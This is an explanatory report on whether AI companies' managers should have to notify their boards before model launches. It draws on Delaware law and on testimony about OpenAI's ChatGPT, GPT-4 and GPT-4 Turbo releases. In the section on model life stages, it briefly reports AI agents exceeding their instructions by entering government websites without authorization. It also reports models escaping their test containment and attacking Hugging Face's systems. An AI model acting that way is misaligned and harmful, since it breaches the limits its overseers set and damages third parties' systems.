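# Mandatory board notification before major AI model launches and deployments

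## What a board notification rule is and what it is for

A board notification rule requires a company's managers to tell its board of directors about a planned event before it happens. At an AI company, the event might be the public release of a new model, the first use of that model by the company's own staff, or a partner's release of it to the partner's customers. The rule gives directors information and some time to use it, but no veto. The best-known argument for such a rule comes from OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, later said that the board learned of the launch on Twitter, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

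### What directors do and how they find things out

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, as is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In sizeable companies, executives manage the business under the board's direction. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the board chooses and oversees the chief executive and the rest of the leadership team, who hire and manage everybody else. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, a law firm's guide for listed companies, also lists significant policies, strategic direction and the oversight of risk among the board's tasks. Executives run day-to-day operations, which would ordinarily include setting the date of a product launch.

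Directors hold their power as a group. To pass a resolution, a majority of the board must ordinarily attend the meeting and a majority of those present must vote in favour. Without a meeting, every director must consent in writing. A director who is worried about a launch therefore cannot stop it alone, and must first gather and persuade colleagues. That takes days at least, so a message to one board member the evening before a release is nearly useless.

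Directors also see very little for themselves. Most have other jobs and do not sit in on training runs or read raw test results, so they work from what the officers bring them. Under the Delaware Code, a director who relies in good faith on officers' reports has full legal protection in doing so. Toner described the chief executive as the board's "main source of information about the company". This arrangement works well enough when managers volunteer what matters, but badly when the person who most wants to launch a product also decides what the directors hear about it. A notification rule takes away part of that person's choice.

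### Committees, nonprofit parents and public benefit corporations

AI companies have added some structure to this basic picture, and a rule has to fit it.

A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board delegates some of its powers. Delaware law lets the board delegate nearly all of its authority, though a committee cannot, for example, change the bylaws. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) shows that a committee's membership and powers can change while its name stays the same. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. By September Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with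 the full board, could delay a release until it was satisfied.

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit subsidiary. The charity has a mission and no shareholders, and the subsidiary can raise money from investors. At OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation is the parent and OpenAI Group PBC is the subsidiary. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the subsidiary's directors and can replace them at any time.

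"The board" is therefore ambiguous at OpenAI. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, but it oversees safety across the whole company. Most directors sit on both boards, so notifying either board would usually reach nearly everyone. But the SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the subsidiary's as a non-voting observer. The Foundation has since appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the same terms. A rule that required notice only to the subsidiary's voting directors would miss Kolter and Christiano, two of the people whose job is safety.

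Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs. A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) explains that the ruling left directors wide discretion if they are disinterested and informed and have a rational purpose. OpenAI Group's directors also have a stricter obligation to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security questions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this condition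 when the company restructured in 2025.

### Safety boards that are not boards of directors

Several review bodies inside AI companies are called boards, either officially or in the press, although their members need not be directors. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) causes the most confusion. In a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described it as a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body with processes dating from 2021. The DSB reviewed models that reached capability thresholds agreed by the two companies, before their first release or before "downstream deployment", meaning use in a further product. For each review, staff documented how they had looked for risks and dealt with them. The DSB reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

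That is a real check, but it is a check within management. The DSB could not dismiss a chief executive, and telling it about a launch did not mean telling any director. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risk evaluations, is also part of management. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* recounts that, in the framework OpenAI published in December 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms and the board of directors ranked above the group. According to Microsoft's 2024 transparency report, a Responsible AI Council of senior leaders runs the company's responsible AI programme, while a committee of the board of directors oversees it.

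Press accounts blur the difference between review bodies and committees of directors. Futurism's *Under Oath*, on the 2026 testimony of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, uses "internal safety board" for the body that reviewed new models. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, uses nearly the same phrase for the SSC, which is made up of directors. The confusion matters because directors need to know what the review body decided. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

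### From a later report to a right of approval

Directors can have more or less say over an event. Four arrangements cover most of the range.

| Arrangement | When directors hear | What directors can do | If directors do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later report | After the event | Ask what happened; order changes for next time | The event has already happened |
| Prior notice | Before the event | Ask questions; call a meeting; press managers to wait | The event goes ahead |
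| Consultation | Before, with a set period for discussion | Question and advise while managers hold off | The event goes ahead when the period ends |
| Approval right | Before the event | Refuse, delay or attach conditions | The event does not go ahead |

The most important difference, shown in the last column, is who has to act. Under a notice rule, the directors must organise themselves to interrupt a plan already in motion, whereas under an approval right, the managers must get the board's approval before they proceed.

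The table omits two powers because a board has them under every arrangement. It can replace the chief executive, and because managers work under its direction, a majority of directors can instruct them to hold a launch even where the rule provides only for notice. "No veto" therefore means that the notification rule itself adds no power to refuse. Prior notice is meant to let directors use their ordinary powers while the decision is still open. If they learn of a launch afterwards, the board can still complain or dismiss someone, but customers will already have the product.

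Firing a chief executive is a poor substitute for questioning a launch before it happens. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but they failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go, and he soon returned to the job. A board that learns of a launch two weeks ahead can take a much smaller step, such as asking for another round of tests.

A notification rule cannot stop a launch by itself, however. Managers can notify the directors, the directors can fail to meet, and the model can ship on schedule without anyone breaking the rule. The value of a notice right depends on its holder's other powers. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the arrangement as the company's outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the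 trustees receive advance notice of certain key board actions and may ask the company for information. The company can withhold some material, such as customers' confidential data. These rights don't let the trustees block anything, but they also elect directors, which gives managers good reason to take the trustees' questions seriously. By October 2026 the trustees filled four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, one of them vacant, by the count in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

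Under OpenAI's December 2023 framework, reports went to the company's leadership and board at the same time. Leadership made the decisions, and the board held "the right to reverse decisions", as quoted by ETV Bharat. That right is less useful the shorter the time between the report and the launch. If the board has only a day, it will in practice be reversing a release that has already happened.

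The SSC now stands near the approval end of the range. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee has an effective approval right over safety and security matters, up to halting a release. The group also points out that OpenAI has not published the contract language, so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends. There is some evidence that the committee has used this right. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial over OpenAI's change from its nonprofit origins, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more information had delayed one on many other occasions.

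Those other occasions are more relevant to a notification rule because they suggest that questions can slow a launch without a formal vote. The evidence is limited, though, because the questions came from a committee that managers knew could have halted the release. A board that is only notified, and has a reputation for passivity, might get slower answers, or none before launch day.

### Where notice could fall in the life of a model

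An AI model launches in several stages, and at each stage managers make decisions that directors might want to hear about beforehand.

*Training* is the first stage, in which the developer runs large amounts of data through a network of computers to produce the model. A rule could require notice before a large training run begins or before managers resume one they have paused. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization.

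In *testing*, staff measure what the model can do and try to provoke harmful behaviour (red teaming). At this stage, it is natural to notify the board when results show a capability jump, meaning a rise in ability large enough to change the risks of using or releasing the model, rather than on a set date. Testing can itself do harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the environment meant to contain them and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain notes that it is not public whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier containment failures. A rule that took effect only at public release would not have required notice to the board, because the tests involved an unreleased model.

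The next stage is *internal deployment*, when the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. This often begins well before any customer sees the model. A rule could require notice to the board before the first such use. Written policies differ on whether they cover this stage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, covers models in internal use, while its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, deals largely with models in external use.

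*Limited access* means a preview for a restricted group of outsiders. Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant built partly on GPT-4, in a limited preview, then widened access in steps while fixing problems. The preview is the easiest time to learn something and change course, but managers may well consider it too small to mention to directors.

*Public release* is the stage most people think of, and the decision can stay open until late. OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised security concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Notice is most useful after the main test results are in and before the company publicly announces a date. Directors have little to judge before the results, and managers will resist a delay once the date is public because it would be embarrassing.

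*Partner deployment* makes the model available to another organisation, to offer to its own users or to use in its own operations. Microsoft carried out a further safety review of its products after the joint DSB review, which makes sense because a product can add safeguards or new risks. This further review also means that the partner has its own timetable, so the developer's directors could be told about the developer's launch but not the partner's.

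*Later upgrades* change a model that is already in use. The developer may connect it to new tools, loosen a restriction or swap in a stronger version under the same name. Microsoft updated its measurements each time Bing Chat changed. A notification rule similarly needs to cover upgrades. Otherwise, managers could fully notify the board about a modest first version, then add powerful features without telling it.

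## Launches that OpenAI's directors learned of late

Nearly all the public evidence of directors learning too late about an AI launch comes from about a year at OpenAI. When the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, outside directors found out from social media. That winter, Altman reportedly misinformed the board about which additions to GPT-4 had passed a safety review. Microsoft gave users in India an early version of GPT-4 before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it, and a director learned of the test when an employee mentioned it in passing. According to Mira Murati's testimony, Altman falsely told her in 2023 that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from Deployment Safety Board review.

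Nobody has documented a comparable episode at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Those companies may keep their directors better informed, or their directors may simply never have complained in public. Outsiders know about OpenAI's board discussions because the board fired the chief executive and a co-founder later sued, and former directors and executives testified under oath in the lawsuit.

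### The trial behind the testimony

Most of the sworn evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which a federal court in Oakland heard over three weeks in April and May 2026. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning the charity's purpose and enriching themselves. The directors' knowledge of launches was a side issue in the case. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Toner, Murati and others mainly to attack Altman's credibility.

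The nine jurors deliberated for two hours on May 18 and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide the merits of the claims (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued too late was a question of fact.

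So no court has decided whether the witnesses described the launches accurately. A ruling on the merits might not have decided it either, because a court could resolve Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment without determining who knew about ChatGPT before its launch.

The testimony still deserves more weight than an interview, since the witnesses risked perjury charges and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them. But Murati and the former directors Toner and Tasha McCauley appeared only in excerpts from recorded depositions, which reporters in the courtroom condensed further. Some of their articles contradict one another on basic facts, such as which model a witness meant.

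"The board" in these accounts mostly means the outside directors. Among them, Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Shivon Zilis worked for Musk's companies. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, were also directors, and at least one of them very likely knew ChatGPT was coming. The distinction matters when drafting a notification rule, because Altman could have met a requirement to notify "a director" by telling Brockman.

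### ChatGPT, November 2022

Toner first told the story publicly in May 2024, on The TED AI Show podcast. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she presented the launch as part of a longer pattern. She said Altman had withheld information for years and had an innocuous-sounding explanation whenever directors raised a concern.

Two years later she gave the same account under oath. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial, record her saying that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, but she concluded from it that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

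Zilis, who sat on the board from 2020 to 2023, testified in person that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch as big as ChatGPT's happening "without any semblance of board communication". She said this was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman* reports that the complaint came up in a board meeting. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) places the complaint in the turmoil before the release. That can't be right if the directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, so the complaint presumably came afterwards.

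Zilis has strong ties to Musk, the plaintiff. She works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that she was at first a co-plaintiff but withdrew before the trial, and that OpenAI alleged she knew of Musk's plan for a competitor while she was still a director. Musk's lawyers represented her, and OpenAI's lawyer spent much of the cross-examination on differences between her answers in court and in her deposition.

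Zilis has ties to Musk, but she also considered Altman a friend and sent him a supportive message after the firing. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reports that she had also voted for the 2023 Microsoft investment that Musk's suit attacked. The central fact does not depend on her, because Toner had said the same thing two years before the trial. Toner had her own reason to justify the firing, since she had voted for it and lost her seat as a result, but she does not share Zilis's ties to Musk. Zilis adds the claim that the whole board objected, which calls for more caution.

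Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the firing, gave a reasonable reply to Toner and McCauley in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. On this view, the managers were putting a new interface on an existing model, and nobody could have known that it would become one of the most widely used products in the world.

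That explains why a manager might honestly have thought the launch was not a matter for the board. It does not contradict Toner, because Taylor and Summers did not say that anyone had told the directors. Toner also did not claim that ChatGPT was dangerous. In testimony quoted by Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, she said the board's main worries were Altman's leadership and relationships with investors, rather than the safety of ChatGPT.

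Altman does not seem to have broken any rule. In 2022, OpenAI had no published rule requiring managers to tell directors about a launch, and its first safety framework to give the board a defined role in release decisions came more than a year later. A rule limited to new models might not have covered ChatGPT anyway, because the launch gave anyone with a web browser a new, free way to talk to an existing model.

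The former directors also deserve some criticism. A majority of them could have ordered the managers to give notice of future launches, and the matter came up at a meeting. No account of the period mentions them adopting a written rule. Toner's remark that she was used to being uninformed suggests the board had come to accept the arrangement, at least for a while.

Press accounts differ on which launch Toner meant when she complained that the board "did not know about it beforehand". Local News Matters links the complaint to the release of "ChatGPT-4", a product that never existed under that name. The Verge and Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) link it to the original ChatGPT, and they are very likely right. The directors were discussing additions to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, so they knew about that model well before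 OpenAI released it in March 2023.

### The three GPT-4 additions, winter 2022

The directors heard about a plan for GPT-4 in advance, but they were told that the DSB had approved three additions when it had approved only one. This account comes from an excerpt of a 2025 book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the excerpt, which calls the additions "somewhat controversial". That description suggests that the directors had a reason to care whether the DSB had approved them.

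Toner's deposition also helps explain why a wrong answer does so much damage. She said that making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, which Robertson and colleagues take to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. A part-time director certainly can't tell whether a new GPT-4 feature is safe by looking at it, but can find out whether a competent group examined it and what that group decided. If the report of that decision is wrong, the director loses almost the only fact about safety that was available.

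The evidence for this account is weaker than for ChatGPT. It became public through a book rather than court testimony, and Hagey's insiders had taken sides by then, since Toner, Sutskever and Murati had all begun documenting Altman's conduct before the firing. Toner did testify more generally that Altman had failed to give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of the company's products.

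The discrepancy between one approval and three could also have an innocent explanation. Altman may have repeated what a subordinate told him, or mistaken a favourable discussion in the DSB for a decision. The DSB's dated records would show which additions it had approved by the day of the meeting, but neither company has published them.

Whether Altman lied or was mistaken makes little difference to how a notification rule should be designed. Either way, the directors heard about a safety decision from the executive who wanted to ship the features, and he gave them nothing they could check.

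### Microsoft's test in India

An agreed rule applied most clearly to the test in India, because the DSB was supposed to review models like GPT-4 before their first release. Microsoft says the DSB did review GPT-4. The complaint is that Microsoft gave users in India an early version through Bing before that review was finished.

The outside directors learned of a breach in India by chance, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach." She and her colleagues had just spent many hours in briefings with Altman, who had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that people there more or less ignored it.

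Toner's sworn deposition supports the core of this account. She said she had learned that Microsoft had released a version without the DSB's approval. The description of what happened after the board meeting comes from the magazine's reporting.

The sources differ on what Microsoft was testing. The New Yorker passage calls it an early version of ChatGPT, while Hagey's book calls it GPT-4. Zvi also takes it to be GPT-4, as did Musk's lawyer when he asked a witness about the episode at the trial. GPT-4 is the more plausible reading, because it would have been odd to call a test of ChatGPT's existing model a breach.

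The accounts also don't show when Altman learned of the test. They blame him for failing to mention it, which assumes that he knew about it by the time of the meeting. If Microsoft started the test without telling anyone senior at OpenAI, no OpenAI manager could have notified the directors beforehand, however strict the rule. The managers could still have told them afterwards, and news of the test had plainly spread inside the company by the time an employee was calling it a breach.

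Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and testified for Musk, thought the model itself posed no great risk but that the precedent mattered. If a partner can skip the review of a weak model without consequence, it has little reason to wait for the review of a strong one.

Campbell is a fairly credible witness on this point, although she might hold a grudge because she left OpenAI after it dissolved her team. She had signed the employees' letter asking for Altman's return, because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she also told the jury that xAI, the plaintiff's own company, probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

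Zvi argues that the test did lasting harm by putting the idea of Sydney, the Bing chatbot's erratic persona, into later models' training data. That is hard to check, and even if it is true, the DSB might not have foreseen it. Campbell's argument about precedent is stronger because it does not depend on what this particular model did.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the exemption nobody gave

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, in November 2023, the month the board fired Altman. The most direct evidence about it comes from the deposition of Murati, then chief technology officer, which Peters (2026) describes in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel,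 and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, as she understood it, she said no.

Peters describes the model only as one of OpenAI's GPT models. Murati almost certainly meant GPT-4 Turbo, because Toner and McCauley both named it when they described Altman's claim that the model needed no review.

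Some coverage merges the GPT-4 Turbo episode with the test in India. Business Insider reported McCauley as saying that Altman wrongly claimed a legal exemption for GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India", which seems to combine two episodes. The Indian test involved an early version of GPT-4, before that model's release in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo came out eight months later. Local News Matters lists the episodes separately in its account of Toner's deposition. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also separated them when he asked an expert witness about a Microsoft test without review and about a release of GPT-4 Turbo without review. A transcript of McCauley's deposition would show whether she or the reporter combined them.

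The more important conflict is between Murati's and Toner's testimony. Murati said under oath that she made sure GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB. Toner, also under oath, said that OpenAI released the model without a DSB review and that Altman had told the board none was needed.

Murati and Toner may both have been honest. Murati could have sent the model through the review without any of the outside directors hearing of it, which would fit how other news reached them. The review could also have come after the release, and it is just possible that Murati had another model in mind. Murati is the better witness to what happened inside the company, since she was there and Toner was not. If Murati is right, the review process was followed because one executive was sceptical, whereas Toner's account would mean it was not followed.

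Toner and McCauley may well have learned about the false exemption from Murati, by way of Sutskever, so it would be a mistake to count the three as independent witnesses to it. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) recounts that Murati had passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever, who put his concerns into a 52-page memo for the board. McCauley testified that she had received dozens of pages of examples from Sutskever. If the two directors did learn about the exemption this way, their testimony confirms only that they had heard the story.

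Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. When lawyers asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always" (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Yet she had wanted Altman back as chief executive, criticised the directors for a process that nobody could trust, and described her complaints as "completely management related". She had no obvious wish to help Musk or vindicate the board, which makes her account of the exemption more believable.

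Altman may have made an honest mistake, though this is an inference and he is not reported to have said so. GPT-4 Turbo was a revision of a model that the DSB had already reviewed, so somebody had to ask whether it needed its own review. Kwon might have said something cautious that Altman took as agreement that it didn't. Murati called the gap between the two men "misalignment", which leaves room for a misunderstanding. But a company that lets an important exemption rest on one person's memory of a conversation with a lawyer will struggle to tell misunderstandings from lies.

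Musk's side also asked an expert, David Schizer, what a board should do about such conduct. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School who specialises in nonprofit governance. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that he charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was core to OpenAI's mission.

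Schizer did not witness any of these events, and his opinion depends on Molo's assumptions being true. Murati contradicted one of them when she testified that the review took place. His reasoning still holds, however. A safe outcome does not show that the decision was sound, and directors who excuse skipped reviews because nothing went wrong will keep doing so until something does. Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need that knowledge to say what a nonprofit's board is responsible for, which seems right.

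### What Altman and OpenAI say in reply

Altman said under cross-examination that he disagreed with these witnesses' depiction of him as dishonest and believed himself to be "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). His lawyers later complained in a brief that Molo had presented "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*.

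OpenAI's broader defence was that Musk had sued to damage a competitor. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said he could not tolerate the success of a company he had abandoned, and accused him of a campaign against it that included press attacks, legal harassment and a sham takeover bid. This is a serious point about the lawsuit, and it explains why the jury heard so much about Altman's character. It has less force against the witnesses, because Toner's podcast and Hagey's book came out before the trial and Murati had campaigned for Altman's return.

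Altman's general denial and the argument about Musk's motives do not include a different account of who told whom about a launch. The closest thing to one is Taylor and Summers's explanation of ChatGPT.

OpenAI also relies on an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which the reconstituted board hired after Altman's return to review the events behind his firing. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the earlier board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion in firing him, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the decision did not result from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business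 partners. The board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

The finding about product safety is a weaker rebuttal of the former directors than people often assume. Toner said that ChatGPT's safety was not the board's main worry, and when the board announced the firing, it accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of releasing a dangerous product. Directors can think a product is probably fine and still not trust the person who describes it to them. The public summary of the review does not say whether managers told the board about ChatGPT, how many of the GPT-4 additions had approval, or who exempted GPT-4 Turbo.

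OpenAI never released a report, so outsiders cannot look for the answers in the full findings. The New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes describe oral briefings instead, and who received them is disputed. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the briefings, and an unnamed person with direct knowledge called that a lie. Some directors told the magazine that continuing doubts might make another investigation necessary. Zilis testified that the failure to tell the public what had really happened troubled her most about the episode.

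Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. There is no reason to doubt them, and their account is good news about the board of 2024. But it is weak evidence about 2022, because they were dealing with Altman soon after he had lost his job over doubts about his candour with directors, when he had every reason to be careful with the new ones.

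The earlier board also weakened its own case. Its members explained very little to employees and the public at the time. They had examples, including some about safety reviews, but most of the staff threatened to resign without having heard them. If the directors had recorded their complaints about ChatGPT and India when they first made them, they could have shown a history of requests and refusals. Instead they had to rely largely on a memo that colleagues had assembled in the weeks before the firing.

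### What failed in each case

A different part of the reporting process failed each time, so a single remedy would not cover all of them.

| Episode | What failed | How outside directors found out | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No duty to notify | Social media | Toner's podcast interview; sworn testimony from Toner and Zilis |
| GPT-4 additions, winter 2022 | A false or unchecked report | Altman told them of the approvals; Toner later learned that two were missing | Hagey's book |
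| GPT-4 test in India, before March 2023 | A partner acted outside the review process | An employee asked McCauley about it | Toner's sworn testimony; Hagey's book; The New Yorker |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | An exemption on one person's word | Altman told them that no review was needed; the contrary account probably came through Sutskever's memo | Sworn testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley, in conflict over whether a review took place |

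A simple notification rule would have made the clearest difference with ChatGPT. The company could have met it with almost no effort by sending the outside directors one email a couple of weeks before the launch. The directors might well have replied that a research preview on an old model sounded fine. In that case they would have had no grievance, and Altman would have had a record that he had asked.

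The same rule would have changed nothing for the GPT-4 additions, because the board already had notice of them. It lacked the DSB's own record of its decision. If a rule requires managers to inform directors but not to attach the underlying record, directors will be in Toner's position, with a confident statement they can't check without an investigation.

The India incident began outside OpenAI. OpenAI could require its managers to report what they knew, but whether they knew in time depended on Microsoft. The later failure to tell the board was a separate problem and easier to prevent, since OpenAI only needed to make someone responsible for informing it when a partner skipped a review. Instead, a director heard from an employee who happened to catch her on her way out.

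GPT-4 Turbo shows a weakness that a drafter could easily build into a new rule by accident. If managers must notify the board only about models that need a safety review, whoever declares that a model needs no review also cancels the notice. The directors would not hear about the launches where someone had decided to skip the review, unless managers also had to report the exemption.

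## What the law already requires managers to tell a board

Delaware law does not require managers to tell directors about a product launch in advance. Directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about the company's most serious risks, and officers must deal with warning signs in their own area or report them upward. Those duties could cover a launch that managers have reason to think is illegal or very dangerous, but probably not one that looks routine, as ChatGPT's did in 2022.

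Most of this law comes from lawsuits that stockholders brought after something went badly wrong. The courts were deciding how far directors could fall short before they had to pay damages, so a company can comply fully with this law and still keep its board poorly informed.

### What the statute gives directors

A board can use its bylaws or a resolution to require officers to notify it of launches, because section 142 of the Delaware Code gives officers the duties set in those documents. The statute itself doesn't require this notice. Directors who delegate safety to a committee are still responsible for overseeing the company as a whole.

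Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. The same protection covers reliance on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the experts' competence. Directors need not make their own inquiry into an expert's report, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). But law professor Pierluigi Matera warns in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the section does not protect blind reliance.

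OpenAI's directors could at first rely on what Altman reportedly told them about the GPT-4 additions. Once Toner learned it was wrong, she had less excuse for accepting his next statement without checking it. A director in that position has both a legal and a practical reason to ask for the review body's own record.

Under Section 220(d), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, any director may examine the corporation's books and other records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. If managers refuse, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) describes this access as "virtually unfettered". Stockholders have a much narrower right. They must state a purpose and describe the records they want, and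 they can usually get only formal documents such as board minutes.

Directors have a strong right to inspect company records, but it helps only those who already know what to ask for. A director could not have demanded the ChatGPT launch plan without suspecting a launch was coming. Even a fast court order enforcing that right would often arrive after the release.

Section 220 also leaves a gap for companies with a nonprofit parent. It explicitly gives stockholders some access to a subsidiary's records, but its part on directors mentions only the corporation's own records. Zico Kolter, who is only an observer on the board of OpenAI's subsidiary, might therefore have to rely on the company's own rules to get the subsidiary's test results.

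### How the courts built the oversight duty

The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision. Caremark International, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The court approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system. That system should give the board information that is timely and accurate enough to reach informed judgments about the company's performance and legal compliance.

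*Caremark* comes closest to a rule about launches with the word "timely," which suggests that directors should hear of a serious problem while they can still act on it. But Chancellor Allen left the details of the reporting system to the board's judgment, and a board could reasonably have settled on quarterly reports.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the *Caremark* standard and showed how hard it is to breach. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit against the bank's directors because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though that system had failed. According to *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026), the court said directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set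 one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

*Stone* also classed the duty as one of loyalty, so a stockholder has to show bad faith. Company charters commonly protect directors from paying damages for careless mistakes, but they cannot do so for disloyalty. Under *Stone*, directors with a working reporting system are not liable merely because one launch went unreported.

The Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. According to the court's opinion, the company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Three people died, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee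 on food safety and no procedure that required managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board minutes showed no sign that the directors heard of them.

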